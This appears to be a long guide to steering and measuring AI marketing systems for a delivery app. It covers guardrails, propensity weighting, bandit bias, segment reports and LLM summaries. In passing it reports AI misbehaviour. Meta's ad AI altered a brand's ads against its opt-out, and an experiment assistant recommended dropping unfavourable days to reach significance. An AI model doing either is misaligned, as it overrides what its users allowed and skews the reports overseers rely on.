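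Generated pictures raise the same difficulty. In *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, Parisi (2026) interviewed Brie Read, chief executive of the British clothing brand Snag. Read says Meta's software altered Snag's advertisements without the company's knowledge, making models thinner and replacing Black models with white women, even though she had opted out of every AI feature. Meta said in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026) that advertisers can opt out of such tests in their account settings at any time, but a spokesperson did not comment on the record about Snag's case. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that Meta's terms make the advertiser responsible for reviewing what the AI produces, but an advertiser can hardly review pictures it doesn't know about.

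### Written instructions

Staff can guide a language model in ordinary words, such as "never promise a delivery time", so they can express wishes that they could never turn into code or points. But an instruction lacks the fixed point value of a penalty and the code that enforces a hard limit. It makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, and nobody can tell from the wording how often the model will depart from it.

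At an industry event that Digiday covered in May 2026, an anonymous attendee complained that a model will "reinterpret your intent over time and start to break out of those guardrails". That is one person's impression, but *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026), written by engineers at Meta, gives a fuller account of a comparable failure. It describes an AI agent that added columns of data to the systems behind Meta's recommendations. The engineers had given the agent all the relevant knowledge, including each subsystem's naming rules and the ways of handling more than ten data sources. These instructions were all correct, and the agent did well in demonstrations. In production, however, it began to use them in the wrong places, and applied one subsystem's naming rules in another.

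They also tried a different single agent, which succeeded in 70–80% of tasks when an engineer wrote special instructions for each one and in 10–20% when nobody did.

They solved this by giving the language model fewer decisions. A program of 1,300 lines now takes each request through seven fixed steps. It checks whether the column already exists, collects missing details, looks for active warnings and checks whether a human reviewer is required. Only the sixth step uses a language model's reasoning, when the program hands the job to one of 14 agents, each specialised in a single area. An agent can't skip the reviewer, because the check comes before the agent starts.

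Rijo (2026), in *Meta splits one AI agent into 14 specialists after it hallucinated*, reports that preparing a column used to take up to four days and now takes less than an hour. This doesn't show how many errors remain. Rijo also notes that Meta's engineers don't say whether these columns serve advertising. The case is about internal data work, where a wrong name can visibly break something. A misleading discount offer breaks nothing, which seems a reason to want more checks in code for customer messages.

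Meta (2026) describes a similar division in its privacy systems, where fixed rules settle about 85% of cases and a language model handles the rest, at roughly 400 times the cost. Code applies the same data-masking rule to both sets of results. The delivery app could similarly let a model write a friendly sentence about groceries while code inserts the price and deadline from the database. Some written wishes are fairly easy to turn into code. MediaPost's *Meta To Advertisers* reports that Meta lets advertisers list words to keep out of AI-generated text. Software can check exactly for a listed word, but a ban on "free" would not block "costs you nothing".

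### Who may receive what

Eligibility rules are mostly hard limits, and they depend on accurate and complete customer data. If someone opts out of alcohol offers on the website but the record never reaches the messaging system, the system won't block those offers. Staff also have to decide what happens when a record is missing. Treating every customer of unknown age as a minor loses some sales to adults, but treating them all as adults sends wine offers to teenagers.

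Even with perfect data, these rules determine only who *may* receive a message, and the executor selects the recipients from that group. Suppose the delivery app is recruiting couriers and makes 100,000 men and 100,000 women eligible to see the advertisement, with a budget to reach half of them. If the executor predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.9% of women will click, has no other information about them, and selects the people most likely to click, it will select all 100,000 men. No women will see the advertisement because of a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the prediction, even though the rule treated everyone alike.

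*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) measured who saw real job and housing ads that the researchers bought on Facebook. Delivery differed significantly by sex and race. Competition between advertisers was enough to skew delivery. For example, if others paid more to reach women, a job ad could be shown mostly to men. Changing an ad's headline, text or image could also change who saw it, even with the same bid and target audience. The skew could be there from the start of an ad's run, so Facebook probably classified the images automatically. The results describe Facebook as it was in 2019 and, as the researchers stress, apply only to the ads they studied.

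Facebook gave advertisers no breakdown of their audience by race, so the researchers had to devise a way to estimate it. An ordinary advertiser would have seen neutral settings and a good click rate. In 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads. The system would compare the people who have seen an ad with the people eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race, and adjust delivery to narrow the difference. The settlement also provided for an independent reviewer to check the results.

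### Ceilings

People can set a maximum number of messages or amount of spending, which code enforces by keeping count and stopping at the limit. Spending caps can also protect learning. According to Digiday, the pharmaceutical company Bayer uses them so that buying software does not rely too heavily on its established data suppliers, which would leave little room to test new ones.

The count behind a limit can easily leave something out. Capping the executor at two messages a week won't keep a customer to two if the app's standard notifications come from another system. Discounts are harder to cap because their cost arises after the decision to send them. Suppose the executor has a budget of €5,000 and sends 10,000 vouchers worth €5 each, assuming that 8% of customers will use them, at a cost of €4,000. If 20% use them, the cost is €10,000, and customers already have the vouchers by the time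 the count reaches the ceiling. Counting each voucher at full value when it is sent would prevent overspending, but would allow only 1,000 vouchers.

Upper limits also tend to become targets. If every message has a small positive expected reward and no penalty, the executor will send each customer the maximum. Staff who meant "two at most, and usually fewer" also need to set a penalty for each message, because the limit expresses only "two at most".

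### Writing the guidance

A workable procedure starts with the intent, in words, before anyone opens the settings. The next step is to name an outcome that would betray the intent even though the reward looked good. Staff then add a hard limit against that outcome, or a signal that measures it. For the delivery app, part of the result might look like this:

| Intent | Outcome that would betray it | Limit or signal |
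|---|---|---|
| Win back people who have stopped ordering | Discounts go to people who would have ordered anyway | Signal: orders compared with the holdout |
| Announce genuine offers | A message gives a deadline the offer doesn't have | Limit: code compares the deadline with the offer's end date |
| Recruit couriers from the whole city | Women are eligible but hardly ever see the ad | Signal: women's share of recipients against their share of those eligible |
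| Leave people in peace | Customers switch notifications off | Limit: two a week from all systems together. Signal: switch-offs per 1,000 messages |

A limit is appropriate when even one case would be unacceptable and code can recognise it before sending. A false deadline meets both conditions, but the skew in the courier ad meets neither, because no single showing of the ad is wrong and the pattern appears only in the totals. Staff need a signal for the skew instead of a limit.

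Staff can add a signal to the reward as a penalty, or keep it out and read it themselves. Keeping at least one signal out is worthwhile. If the reward penalises switch-offs, for example, the executor may come to favour whichever channel is hardest to switch off. Switch-offs would then fall while customers grew more irritated, and staff would need another measure, such as complaints, to notice.

The table will also have gaps. Few advertisers would have thought to list "the platform makes our models thinner" as an outcome to watch for, but Snag's customers complained about it. That is a good reason to count complaints from the start and to read some of them.

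## Measuring results by segment when the system chose who got what

Staff who read a segment report want to know whether the executor helps students, for example, and which messages work on them. The holdout shows whether the executor helps, because people were assigned to it at random. Comparing messages is harder, because the executor chose who received each one.

### How a raw table misleads

Suppose the delivery app reports on a segment of 20,000 customers, half of whom order often and half rarely. Message A gets orders from 10% of the frequent buyers and 2% of the infrequent ones. Message B, which carries a discount, does better with both groups, at 11% and 3%. Staff don't want to give discounts to people who would order anyway, so a margin rule steers B towards infrequent buyers. The executor sends A to 9,000 frequent and 1,000 infrequent buyers, and B to everyone else.

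| | Frequent buyers | Rare buyers | Raw report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 900 orders from 9,000 people | 20 from 1,000 | 920 from 10,000, or 9.2% |
| Message B | 110 orders from 1,000 people | 270 from 9,000 | 380 from 10,000, or 3.8% |

B is better in every subgroup but looks worse in the total, which statisticians call a Simpson's reversal. Sending B to the whole segment would have raised orders from 1,300 to 1,400. Anyone who sees only the last column will want to withdraw B, and if the whole segment then received A, orders would fall to 1,200.

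Splitting the table into frequent and rare buyers exposes the error here because the executor used only that one trait. A real executor may use hundreds of details about each customer. Nobody can split a table by all of them, but this isn't necessary because the propensity already sums up how they affected the choice.

### Weighting by propensity

The remedy is to let each person who received a message stand for similar people who didn't. A frequent buyer had a 10% chance of receiving B, so each one who did stands for ten frequent buyers, and her order counts ten times. For an action a, the estimated rate in a segment of n people is

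μ̂(a) = (1/n) · Σ 1(Aᵢ = a) · Yᵢ / pᵢ(a)

Aᵢ is the action person i received, and Yᵢ is 1 if she ordered and 0 if she didn't. The propensity of a for her is pᵢ(a), and 1(Aᵢ = a) is 1 for people who received a and 0 for everyone else. The method is called *inverse propensity weighting*. In the example it gives

A: (900/0.9 + 20/0.1) / 20,000 = 1,200 / 20,000 = 6%

B: (110/0.1 + 270/0.9) / 20,000 = 1,400 / 20,000 = 7%

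These are the rates each message would achieve if the whole segment received it.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. B's result among frequent buyers depends on 110 orders that each count ten times, so a few lucky orders can shift it a lot. The 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about −0.2 to +2.2 percentage points, so staff can't rule out that the two messages are equally good. If the company had split the same 20,000 people evenly at random, the interval would have run from about +0.3 to +1.7. A rule that sends a message mostly to certain people may be good for business, but it gives staff less information about which message works better.

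A *doubly robust* estimator can recover some of the lost precision. It predicts how everyone would respond to the action and then corrects the prediction with the weighted errors among the people who received it:

μ̂(a) = (1/n) · Σ [ mₐ(xᵢ) + 1(Aᵢ = a) · (Yᵢ − mₐ(xᵢ)) / pᵢ(a) ]

Here mₐ(xᵢ) is the predicted response of a person with details xᵢ. Suppose the model predicts that 9% of frequent buyers will order after receiving B, which is 90 orders from the 1,000 who received it, but they place 110. The 20 extra orders count ten times each, which adds 200 orders per 10,000 people and corrects the estimate to 11%. A poor prediction therefore doesn't bias the estimate as long as the propensities are right. In this example, predicting each group's rate perfectly would narrow the interval only slightly, because whether one person orders today is mostly chance.

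### What the log must hold

Measuring results by segment depends on the log. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (Saco, 2026) sets out what a company has to record. The most important entry is the probability the system used in its random draw, after every guardrail had taken effect. Suppose Thompson sampling gives a tone a probability of 18%, and an exploration minimum then raises it to 25%. If the log records 18%, an analyst will count each order 5.6 times instead of four and overstate the tone's success by 39%.

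Saco also calls for the probabilities of the actions the system didn't choose, any floor or ceiling on them, the rule that decides which people enter the analysis, and a reporting date set in advance. If the analysis uses a prediction model, the model must be trained on data from before the choices it helps to score. The delivery app would also need to record the version of the guidance in force at each send, or nobody could tell later why a propensity changed.

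As a simple check on the log, an analyst can gather all the choices with a logged propensity near 25% and see whether the action went out in about a quarter of them. Saco warns that this catches serious errors but can't prove that the log is correct.

Weighting can't help where the propensity is zero. If a hard limit keeps wine offers from customers of unknown age, the log holds no responses from them to reweight. Tiny propensities are nearly as bad, since at 0.001 each customer counts as a thousand. Capping the weights at five afterwards in the example gives 5.5% for A and 4.25% for B, which again makes the wrong message look better. Saco advises companies to keep propensities above a floor at the moment of choice, because trimming later changes the quantity under study. Setting that floor is a decision for staff, since the extra exploration loses some orders.

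Saco's proof assumes that customers arrive separately and that earlier choices don't affect them. But a delivery app messages the same customer every week, and last week's joke may have changed how she reads this week's message. A cautious analyst would limit each claim to one decision per customer, or to the response to the next message, and use the holdout to measure the effect of a whole sequence.

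### Why abandoned options look worse than they are

Weighting deals with who received a message. There is also a bias from the executor's habit of dropping messages that start badly.

Take an action that succeeds half the time. The executor tries it once and repeats it only if the first try succeeds. Half the time the first try fails, the executor stops, and the record shows 0%. A quarter of the time both tries succeed, and the record shows 100%. In the remaining quarter, a success and then a failure leave 50%. The average reported rate is

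½ · 0% + ¼ · 100% + ¼ · 50% = 37.5%

The true rate is 50%. An unlucky start leaves the recorded rate too low, because only a lucky start brings more data, which moves the recorded rate back towards 50%.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens to every option under a broad class of rules that favour whatever has done well, and they extend the result to Thompson sampling. In their smallest example, a system tries two actions once each and gives the third try to the one that did better, with ties going to action 1. The bias of action 2 is then

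−½ · μ₂ · (1 − μ₂) · (1 − μ₁)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true success rates. With μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 0.5 this is −12.5 points, the case above. If both rates are 2%, which is closer to marketing, action 2 shows about 1% on average. Nie and colleagues also simulated five options over 10,000 runs, and the results clustered towards runs in which most or all of the five looked worse than they were.

A company with millions of customers can partly correct this problem by pooling results, so a segment report should add up successes and tries before dividing. Suppose the executor plays the game above separately with 1,000 customers and makes 1,500 tries, of which 750 succeed. The pooled rate is 50%, while the average of the customers' individual rates is still 37.5%. Pooling doesn't help with options that the executor judges once for everybody, because each has only one history. Staff who delete the worst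 performers from the action library will therefore delete some that merely started badly.

How much bias remains in large samples depends on the algorithm. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculated the bias for UCB1 and related methods, which always pick the option with the highest optimistic estimate. When two options tie for best, the bias is close to the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in an estimate. The ratio of bias to standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of sends, so going from a thousand sends to a million reduces the ratio by less than a third. For an option clearly worse than the best, the bias is far smaller than the standard error.

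Ties are probably common in marketing, since two competent greetings seldom differ by much. Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't cover Thompson sampling, but they found in general that more exploration reduces bias and sends inferior options more often. This gives staff a reason to care about exploration even when sales look good. UCB1 also makes no random draw, so every propensity is 0 or 1 and staff can't use weighting to compare messages.

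### Intervals for data the executor collected

A report also needs to state its uncertainty, but an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the results did not influence how much data each option received. In *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) show how this assumption fails when a system briefly tries two equally good options, then gives most of the traffic, say 90%, to whichever is ahead and the rest to the other. Chance decides which one leads. If option A leads, the later data on A, once weighted, have about one-ninth the variance they would have had if A had fallen behind. Over many repetitions, the weighted estimate follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve, and an interval designed for a single curve fits neither. The plain average avoids this problem if the trial period is short, but not if it takes up half the experiment.

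There are several ways around this, and the choice depends mainly on when people look at the results. For a report on a fixed date, *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) reweights the doubly robust estimate to stop periods with extreme propensities from dominating its variance, so the estimate follows the ordinary bell curve again. Saco leaves the estimate unchanged and calculates the width of the interval from the variation that actually occurred. This method is simpler to run, but it comes from a single-author preprint and holds only on the date chosen beforehand.

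Staff who check a dashboard every morning and act when a result becomes significant need *confidence sequences*, intervals that remain valid however often people look. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists several recent ways to construct them. They are wider than intervals designed for a single look. Bibaut and Kallus note that bandit algorithms often contain confidence sequences already, but these are usually much wider than necessary.

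According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), ordinary methods can still give valid inference when the algorithm is *stable*, meaning that its behaviour settles into a predictable pattern. However, Wang and colleagues count Thompson sampling among the unstable algorithms, so a company that buys a system using it shouldn't assume that the vendor's standard confidence intervals are valid.

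When an executor updates in batches, for instance every Sunday night, the easiest method to explain to a marketing team is to analyse only the last batch. The probabilities stay fixed during the week after each update, so an analyst can treat that week as an ordinary experiment and ignore everything before it. *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) describes this method as valid under many different rules for running the earlier batches, and develops procedures that do at least as well while using more of the data. Most companies could start with the last batch alone and see whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

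These methods estimate how well a fixed action works. The executor's own average performance is a different quantity, because the same executor, run twice on the same people, would learn different things. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and Khamaru, 2026) fits a simulated population to the data and uses it to estimate the executor's average reward, with an interval that allows for errors in the simulation. Similarly, the usual interval for the holdout comparison accounts for chance in who was assigned to the holdout, but probably not for chance in what the executor learned that season.

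### How large a segment has to be

The holdout avoids most of these complications, but it demands a great many people. The number a segment needs is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / [h(1 − h) · δ²]

Here p is the share who order without the executor, h is the share of people in the holdout, and δ is the true lift. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% *power*, the probability of detecting a lift that really exists. If 2% of people order anyway, the holdout is 10%, and the executor adds 0.2 points, then

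N = 7.84 · 0.0196 / (0.09 · 0.002²) ≈ 427,000

The delivery app's 8.8 million lapsed customers would fill only twenty segments of that size. A 50% holdout would cut the required segment size to about 154,000 customers, but half the customers would then miss any benefit from the executor. If the lift were half as large, each segment would need four times as many customers.

With the same rates, a test on a segment of 20,000 people has a power of about 9%, so about eleven times in twelve the report will show no significant lift even though the lift is real. When the result is significant, it will greatly exaggerate the lift, because only an estimate above about 0.65 points can reach significance and the true lift is 0.2.

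The delivery app trial gives an idea of how hard it is to measure results by segment. Jeunen and colleagues used earlier customer data to reduce noise, and over the seven months in which staff left the executor alone, they estimated that days with an order rose by 0.2%, give or take 0.27%. That interval includes zero even with the whole audience in the trial. In a segment one fortieth of the size, the margin would be more than six times as wide, at about 1.7%. The trial measured the lift in notification clicks very precisely (+57%, give or take 0.11%), so a report that leads with clicks will always look more conclusive than one that leads with orders.

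### Forty segments at once

Reports rarely stop at one segment. Suppose the executor has no effect on anyone, and staff test 40 segments at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

On average, two segments will show a false effect, and someone will find an explanation for both. With five measures per segment, the average rises to about ten false findings. Overlapping segments, such as students and Friday customers, make the tests dependent, which changes the 87% figure but doesn't solve the problem.

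One answer is to divide the 5% threshold by 40. The resulting threshold of 0.125% per segment keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it also raises the number of people needed per segment from 427,000 to about 900,000, which means few real effects would pass.

*Shrinkage* is often more useful. It pulls each segment's estimate towards the overall lift, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy:

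shrunken lift = overall lift + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] · (segment's lift − overall lift)

The standard error of the segment's estimate is s, and τ is how much the true lifts differ between segments, which an analyst estimates from the spread that noise can't explain. Suppose the overall lift is 0.2 points, τ is 0.1, and two segments both report a lift of 0.9. A segment of 20,000 has a standard error of 0.33, so its estimate shrinks to 0.26. A segment of 427,000 has a standard error of 0.07, so its estimate shrinks only to 0.66. The small segment's estimate shrinks more because its high result was mostly noise.

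Shrinkage can also hide a small group that really differs from the rest. If the executor is harming a few thousand people, their estimate will move towards the overall average, making the harm look smaller. The report should therefore keep the raw figure beside the shrunken one, and staff shouldn't rely on shrunken figures to look for harm.

The most convincing check is to test on fresh data. Staff use March data to pick promising segments, then test only those on April data, with the definitions unchanged. If no segment has a real effect, each has a 5% chance of being picked in March and, if picked, a 2.5% chance of showing a significant effect in the same direction in April. The chance that at least one of the 40 segments passes both tests is about 5%, compared with 87% for March alone. This takes an extra month, and staff have to keep the guidance for those segments steady until it ends,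 which can be hard when the March results look very good.

### When advertisements reach different people

A company can log the propensities in its own app but not on an advertising platform, and the platform's built-in tests don't solve the problem shown in the example with messages A and B.

When an advertiser tests two advertisements, the platform randomly decides which one each user is eligible to see. It then chooses which of the eligible users see it, and it chooses differently for each advertisement. As a result, each advertisement reaches a different mix of people, which Braun and Schwartz (2024) call *divergent delivery* in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*. A difference in clicks may therefore come from the advertisement or from the mix of people who saw it.

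A recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit in the summer of 2018 tested 14 advertisements with Facebook's own experiment tool, on an audience aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. The advertisements reached 96,150 people over three weeks, and the share of women who saw them varied by advertisement. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the advertisements for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ones for a patrol officer. Of two public service announcements included for comparison, one about school attendance had an audience that was 57.0% women, and one about a police sports league had an audience that was 50.8% women.

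Braun and Schwartz show with an invented case how such differences can reverse a result. An audience consists of "Poets" and "Quants", and the advertiser tests one advertisement built on words and one on numbers. The lifts are in arbitrary units:

| | Lift among Poets | Lift among Quants | Quants among those reached | Lift the advertiser sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
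| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words advertisement is better for both types, but the numbers advertisement wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to any advertisement. The delivery app's analysts could correct such a reversal using the propensities. An advertiser cannot, because it has neither the propensities nor the users' types.

The obvious fixes don't make the results of two advertisements comparable. A holdout for each advertisement gives a valid lift for the people that advertisement reached, but the two lifts are still measured on different people. Reweighting by sex or age corrects only for traits that the platform reports, and the algorithm relies more on information the platform doesn't disclose. Some researchers have suggested setting the campaign to maximise reach instead of sales, but Braun and Schwartz point out that an experiment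 run this way still produced unbalanced groups. They don't expect platforms to offer a balanced test, because platforms sell the ability to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. An insider at one platform recalled hearing that switching off this targeting for tests would take two to three years of engineering.

The Detroit data prove that the audiences differed, but not that any comparison was reversed. Braun and Schwartz acknowledge that they couldn't measure the size of the distortion, because nobody outside the platform can run a version of the test with balanced audiences. In their simulations, the distortion disappears when all types of user respond alike and grows when some respond much more than others. An advertiser can't tell which situation applies, which seems reason enough for caution.

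How much this matters depends on what the advertiser wants to know. To choose which advertisement to run on the same platform with the same settings, Braun and Schwartz recommend continuing to use the existing tools, because the real campaign will also combine the advertisement with the platform's choice of audience. They advise against using the result as evidence about the content itself. Suppose the delivery app tests "20% off groceries" against "dinner in 20 minutes" on Facebook and adds the winner to its executor's action library. The Facebook test can't support that transfer, so staff should test the two lines again in the app.

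AMA's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), which summarises the study for marketers, says the fault lies in presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments. Academics have made the same mistake. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) notes that marketing researchers increasingly rely on these tests even though the tests do not truly randomise which consumers see which advertisements.

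### What a segment report should contain

Staff should fix who belongs to each segment before the reporting period starts. If "lapsed customers" means people who haven't ordered by the end of March, customers the executor persuaded to order drop out of the segment, while similar customers in the holdout stay in. Staff also can't measure lift for "people who opened a message", because the holdout has no comparable group.

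An invented report for one segment of the delivery app might then look like this:

| Item | Students, March |
|---|---|
| People | 387,000 served by the executor; 43,000 in the holdout, who received the standard messages |
| Customers who ordered | 2.21% against 2.00% in the holdout |
| Lift and 95% interval | +0.21 points (+0.07 to +0.35); +0.17 after shrinkage towards an overall lift of 0.10 |
| Opt-outs (notifications switched off) | 0.90% against 0.70%; difference +0.20 points (+0.12 to +0.28) |
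| Complaints | 116 against 9, or 30 and 21 per 100,000; difference +9 (−6 to +24) |
| Exploration | 14% of sends used an option that didn't look best at the time; lowest propensity 0.02 |
| Status | One of 40 segments; the lift misses the stricter threshold; retest in April |
| Not tried | Forbidden: alcohol offers to customers of unknown age. Never sent: emails before eight in the morning. Under 500 sends: three of the eight offers |

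Any comparison between messages belongs in a separate table, weighted by propensity and with its own intervals.

In March, the executor gained about 810 customers who ordered and lost about 770 who switched notifications off, and the evidence for the loss is stronger. A report that gave only the lift would make March look like a success because staff would not see the opt-outs. The complaints are too few to support a conclusion, but somebody can read all 125 in an afternoon.

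The share of exploration shows how much readers can learn from the report about alternatives. If it fell from 14% to 1%, the lift would be as reliable as before, but the comparison between messages would depend on a few people with very large weights.

The last row is the easiest to leave out because there are no data to put in it. Without it, a reader who learns that students respond best to discounts in the evening may not realise that the executor hardly ever sent them anything else. The row should also separate options that a rule forbade from options that the executor never chose. Staff can lift a rule they regret, but an option the executor never chose needs a minimum share of sends before anyone can tell whether it works.

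## Turning segment reports into new guidance

In March, the delivery app's executor gained orders from students, but almost as many students switched off notifications. Somebody now has to decide whether to lower the frequency cap for students, rewrite their messages, add a penalty for switch-offs, or wait for the April figures.

### From a finding to a change

The segment report should go to the people who can change the guidance. At the delivery app, these are the head of customer retention, who chose the reward, and the writers who maintain the action library. They need an analyst to explain the intervals. Customer service should also see the report, because its staff know what the complaints were about. In *AI-Powered Personalization*, an article from the messaging software vendor MoEngage, Jennifer Finn of the investment service Wealthsimple says lessons from message tests also feed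 into the product and the wider content strategy.

It makes sense to check switch-offs weekly and lift monthly. If the students' orders and switch-offs came evenly over four weeks, one week's data would show 0.05 points more switch-offs than in the holdout, give or take 0.04, and 0.05 points more orders, give or take 0.07. Staff could see the harm within a week but not the benefit. Weekly checks would also show spikes that a monthly total would hide. In the tax-filing trial, Jeunen and Wheeler found that unsubscriptions from the standard messages spiked after bursts of campaigns.

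Some customers stop reacting to messages but never unsubscribe. Kerim Agalar, a marketer whom MoEngage also interviewed, calls them the "apathy segment" and says most brands wait a year or two before trying to win them back. A monthly count of people who received messages and opened none would reveal them sooner.

The finding about students doesn't determine what to change. The cause might be the number of messages, the hour or the discounts. Staff have to choose one explanation and write down what they expect to see if it is right:

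| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Students switch notifications off more often than the holdout (+0.20 points in March) |
| Suspected cause | The second message each week |
| Change | One message a week instead of two |
| Who gets it | A random half of the students the executor serves |
| Expected result | Switch-offs fall by 0.10 points in four weeks |
| Reason to reject it | Orders fall by more than 0.10 points |
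| Decision | On 31 May, by the head of customer retention |
| Guidance version | Old and new version numbers, with the date of the switch |

With about 193,000 students in each half, the test would detect a true 0.10-point fall in switch-offs about nine times in ten. The interval for orders would be about ±0.09 points, so staff would notice a large loss but could miss a small one. If they changed the cap for every student and compared May with March, they couldn't separate the effect of the cap from a change in how students respond to messages around exams.

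New guidance still needs a test on real customers, even though a live test takes weeks and exposes them to a change that may be worse. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), who work at Amazon, used a language model to simulate 67 past marketing tests, with 1,000 simulated customers in each. The simulation predicted the right direction in 70% of the tests. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%, and a second run of the same real test would have agreed with the first only about 69% of the time. Since the simulation also leaned towards predicting improvements, Hut and Masoero don't treat the 70% as clear evidence of skill. The launch decision based on the simulation matched the one based on the real test in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible decisions.

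### Summaries written by language models

Forty segments with eight rows each make a long report, which a language model can summarise in two pages. But models sometimes misstate figures even when their input is correct. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model that received an altered drug dosage sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. This is worrying for segment reports, because an unusual figure may be the one that staff most need to see.

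In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors add up. Four systems wrote 1,440 memos from companies' official filings, and an automated checker compared 77,272 claims in the memos with the filings. Fewer than 2% of each system's claims contradicted the filings, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. Errors accumulate over many claims just as false findings do over many segments. If 1.3% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 23% in a summary with 20 claims and 48% in one with 50. The errors in the memos tended to cluster, so fewer memos had an error than this calculation predicts, but some had six or more.

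People reviewed 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 188. The number of errors the checker missed is unclear because the preprint still has placeholders for the results of its audit of accepted claims.

The errors that Luo and colleagues describe could also appear in a segment report. A model might present April's figure as March's, turn a loss into a gain, copy a number from the next row, or confuse opt-outs with complaints. One system also wrote 132 times that a company hadn't disclosed a figure when the filings contained it. In a segment report, the same error might read "no opt-out data for students", which would be easy to believe.

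Meta has built an assistant that prevents some of these errors. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the language model chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary code computes every number in the tables and figures. Staff can schedule a report for every morning. The model has to follow a template, and software rejects the report if a section is empty or if a table doesn't link back to the analysis that produced it. With such a template, the delivery app's summary couldn't leave out the opt-outs or the row on what the executor never tried.

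The template made repeated reports more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. But Daley and colleagues found that correctness fell "meaningfully" when the assistant answered questions on a forum, where it had no template to fill. They give no figures, and another language model did the grading.

A model can also misinterpret correct numbers. *DataSage* (2025) describes a data-analysis agent that flagged a campaign's low conversion rate as a problem because it lacked the context that the campaign was meant to build the brand over the long term. Checking the figures against the data would not have caught this error. Code should check every figure in the summary, including its segment, month and unit, against the underlying table. Someone who knows the campaigns should also read the explanations and treat each causal claim as a guess until a test supports it.

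Some people at Meta used the assistant to search for favourable results. One asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period, and in several sessions the model recommended removing unfavourable days. Such searches used to take an analyst hours, which limited them, but each now takes seconds. Meta audits the sessions for this behaviour. Under its rule, people may look anywhere for faults, but they should base a decision to launch on measures, criteria and a duration they fixed beforehand. The delivery app's record of changes includes a threshold and a decision date for the same reason.

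### Dropping the option that did worst

Even an accurate summary can lead to a bad change. Suppose the executor chooses between an urgent tone and a calm one:

| | Urgent | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of customers | 6% convert | 3% convert |
| Other 30% | 3% convert | 6% convert |
| Average if everyone receives it | 5.1% | 3.9% |

If staff dropped the calm tone based on the bottom row, an executor that sends each person the tone that suits them would achieve a conversion rate of 5.1% instead of 6%. Staff would lose 15% of their conversions, all of them among the minority, whose conversion rate would halve.

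Weighting by propensity doesn't prevent this mistake. If the executor sorts people almost perfectly, the raw log shows nearly 6% for both tones, and it is the weighting that produces 5.1% and 3.9%. Those figures are correct, but they describe what each tone would achieve if it were the only one. To decide whether to remove a tone, staff need to know what the executor would achieve without it:

value of an option = average over customers of (best rate with the full library − best rate without that option)

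For the calm tone, this is 0.3 × (6% − 3%) = 0.9 points. Staff can measure it by withholding the calm tone from a random tenth of customers and comparing total conversions. About 60,000 customers would be enough, by the sample-size formula used for segments.

Some options are useless even when groups respond to them differently. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, show that personalisation helps only if the best message differs between groups, which they call a *crossover*. If the minority converted at 5% on the urgent tone and 4% on the calm one, the groups would still differ, but the urgent tone would be best for everyone and the calm tone would add nothing.

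They also analysed two large experiments with messages encouraging flu vaccination, one with 22 versions and one with 19. In the first experiment, choosing a version for each person did 4% better than sending everyone the single best version. In the second, it did 18% better. The example with two tones implies a gain of 18% on the same measure, about the same as in the second experiment.

Pruning can also make sense when a crossover exists, because the executor has to identify which tone each customer prefers. If it picks the right tone for a share q of customers in each group, its conversion rate is 3% + q × 3%, which beats the urgent tone alone only if q exceeds 70%. An executor with little data on each customer may not reach that threshold, in which case staff should drop the calm tone, at least until the executor has more data.

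Repeated pruning is the greater danger. Suppose each of five tones converts a different fifth of customers at 6% and everyone else at 3%. All five average 3.6%, so chance decides which comes last in the report. If staff drop the lowest each quarter, the executor's conversion rate falls from 6% to 5.4%, then 4.8%, 4.2% and finally 3.6%. After a year the company has lost 40% of its conversions, but a report that compares each quarter only with the one before would never show the whole loss.

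Staff can also narrow the library when they write, by producing more versions of whichever messages won. In both flu experiments, Shchetkina and Berman estimate that the most valuable improvement would be to make people's responses to different messages less alike. A sixth urgent message will mostly persuade people who already respond to the other five. Staff time is probably better spent writing for customers who respond to none of the current messages.

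### What the marketers added in the eleven-month trial

All this takes work, and a company might reasonably ask what happens if nobody does it. In the trial by Jeunen and colleagues at the delivery app, which had 8.8 million inactive users and a 10% holdout, marketers actively managed the executor's content, audiences and strategies for four months. They then stopped, and the executor continued learning with a fixed library for the next seven months.

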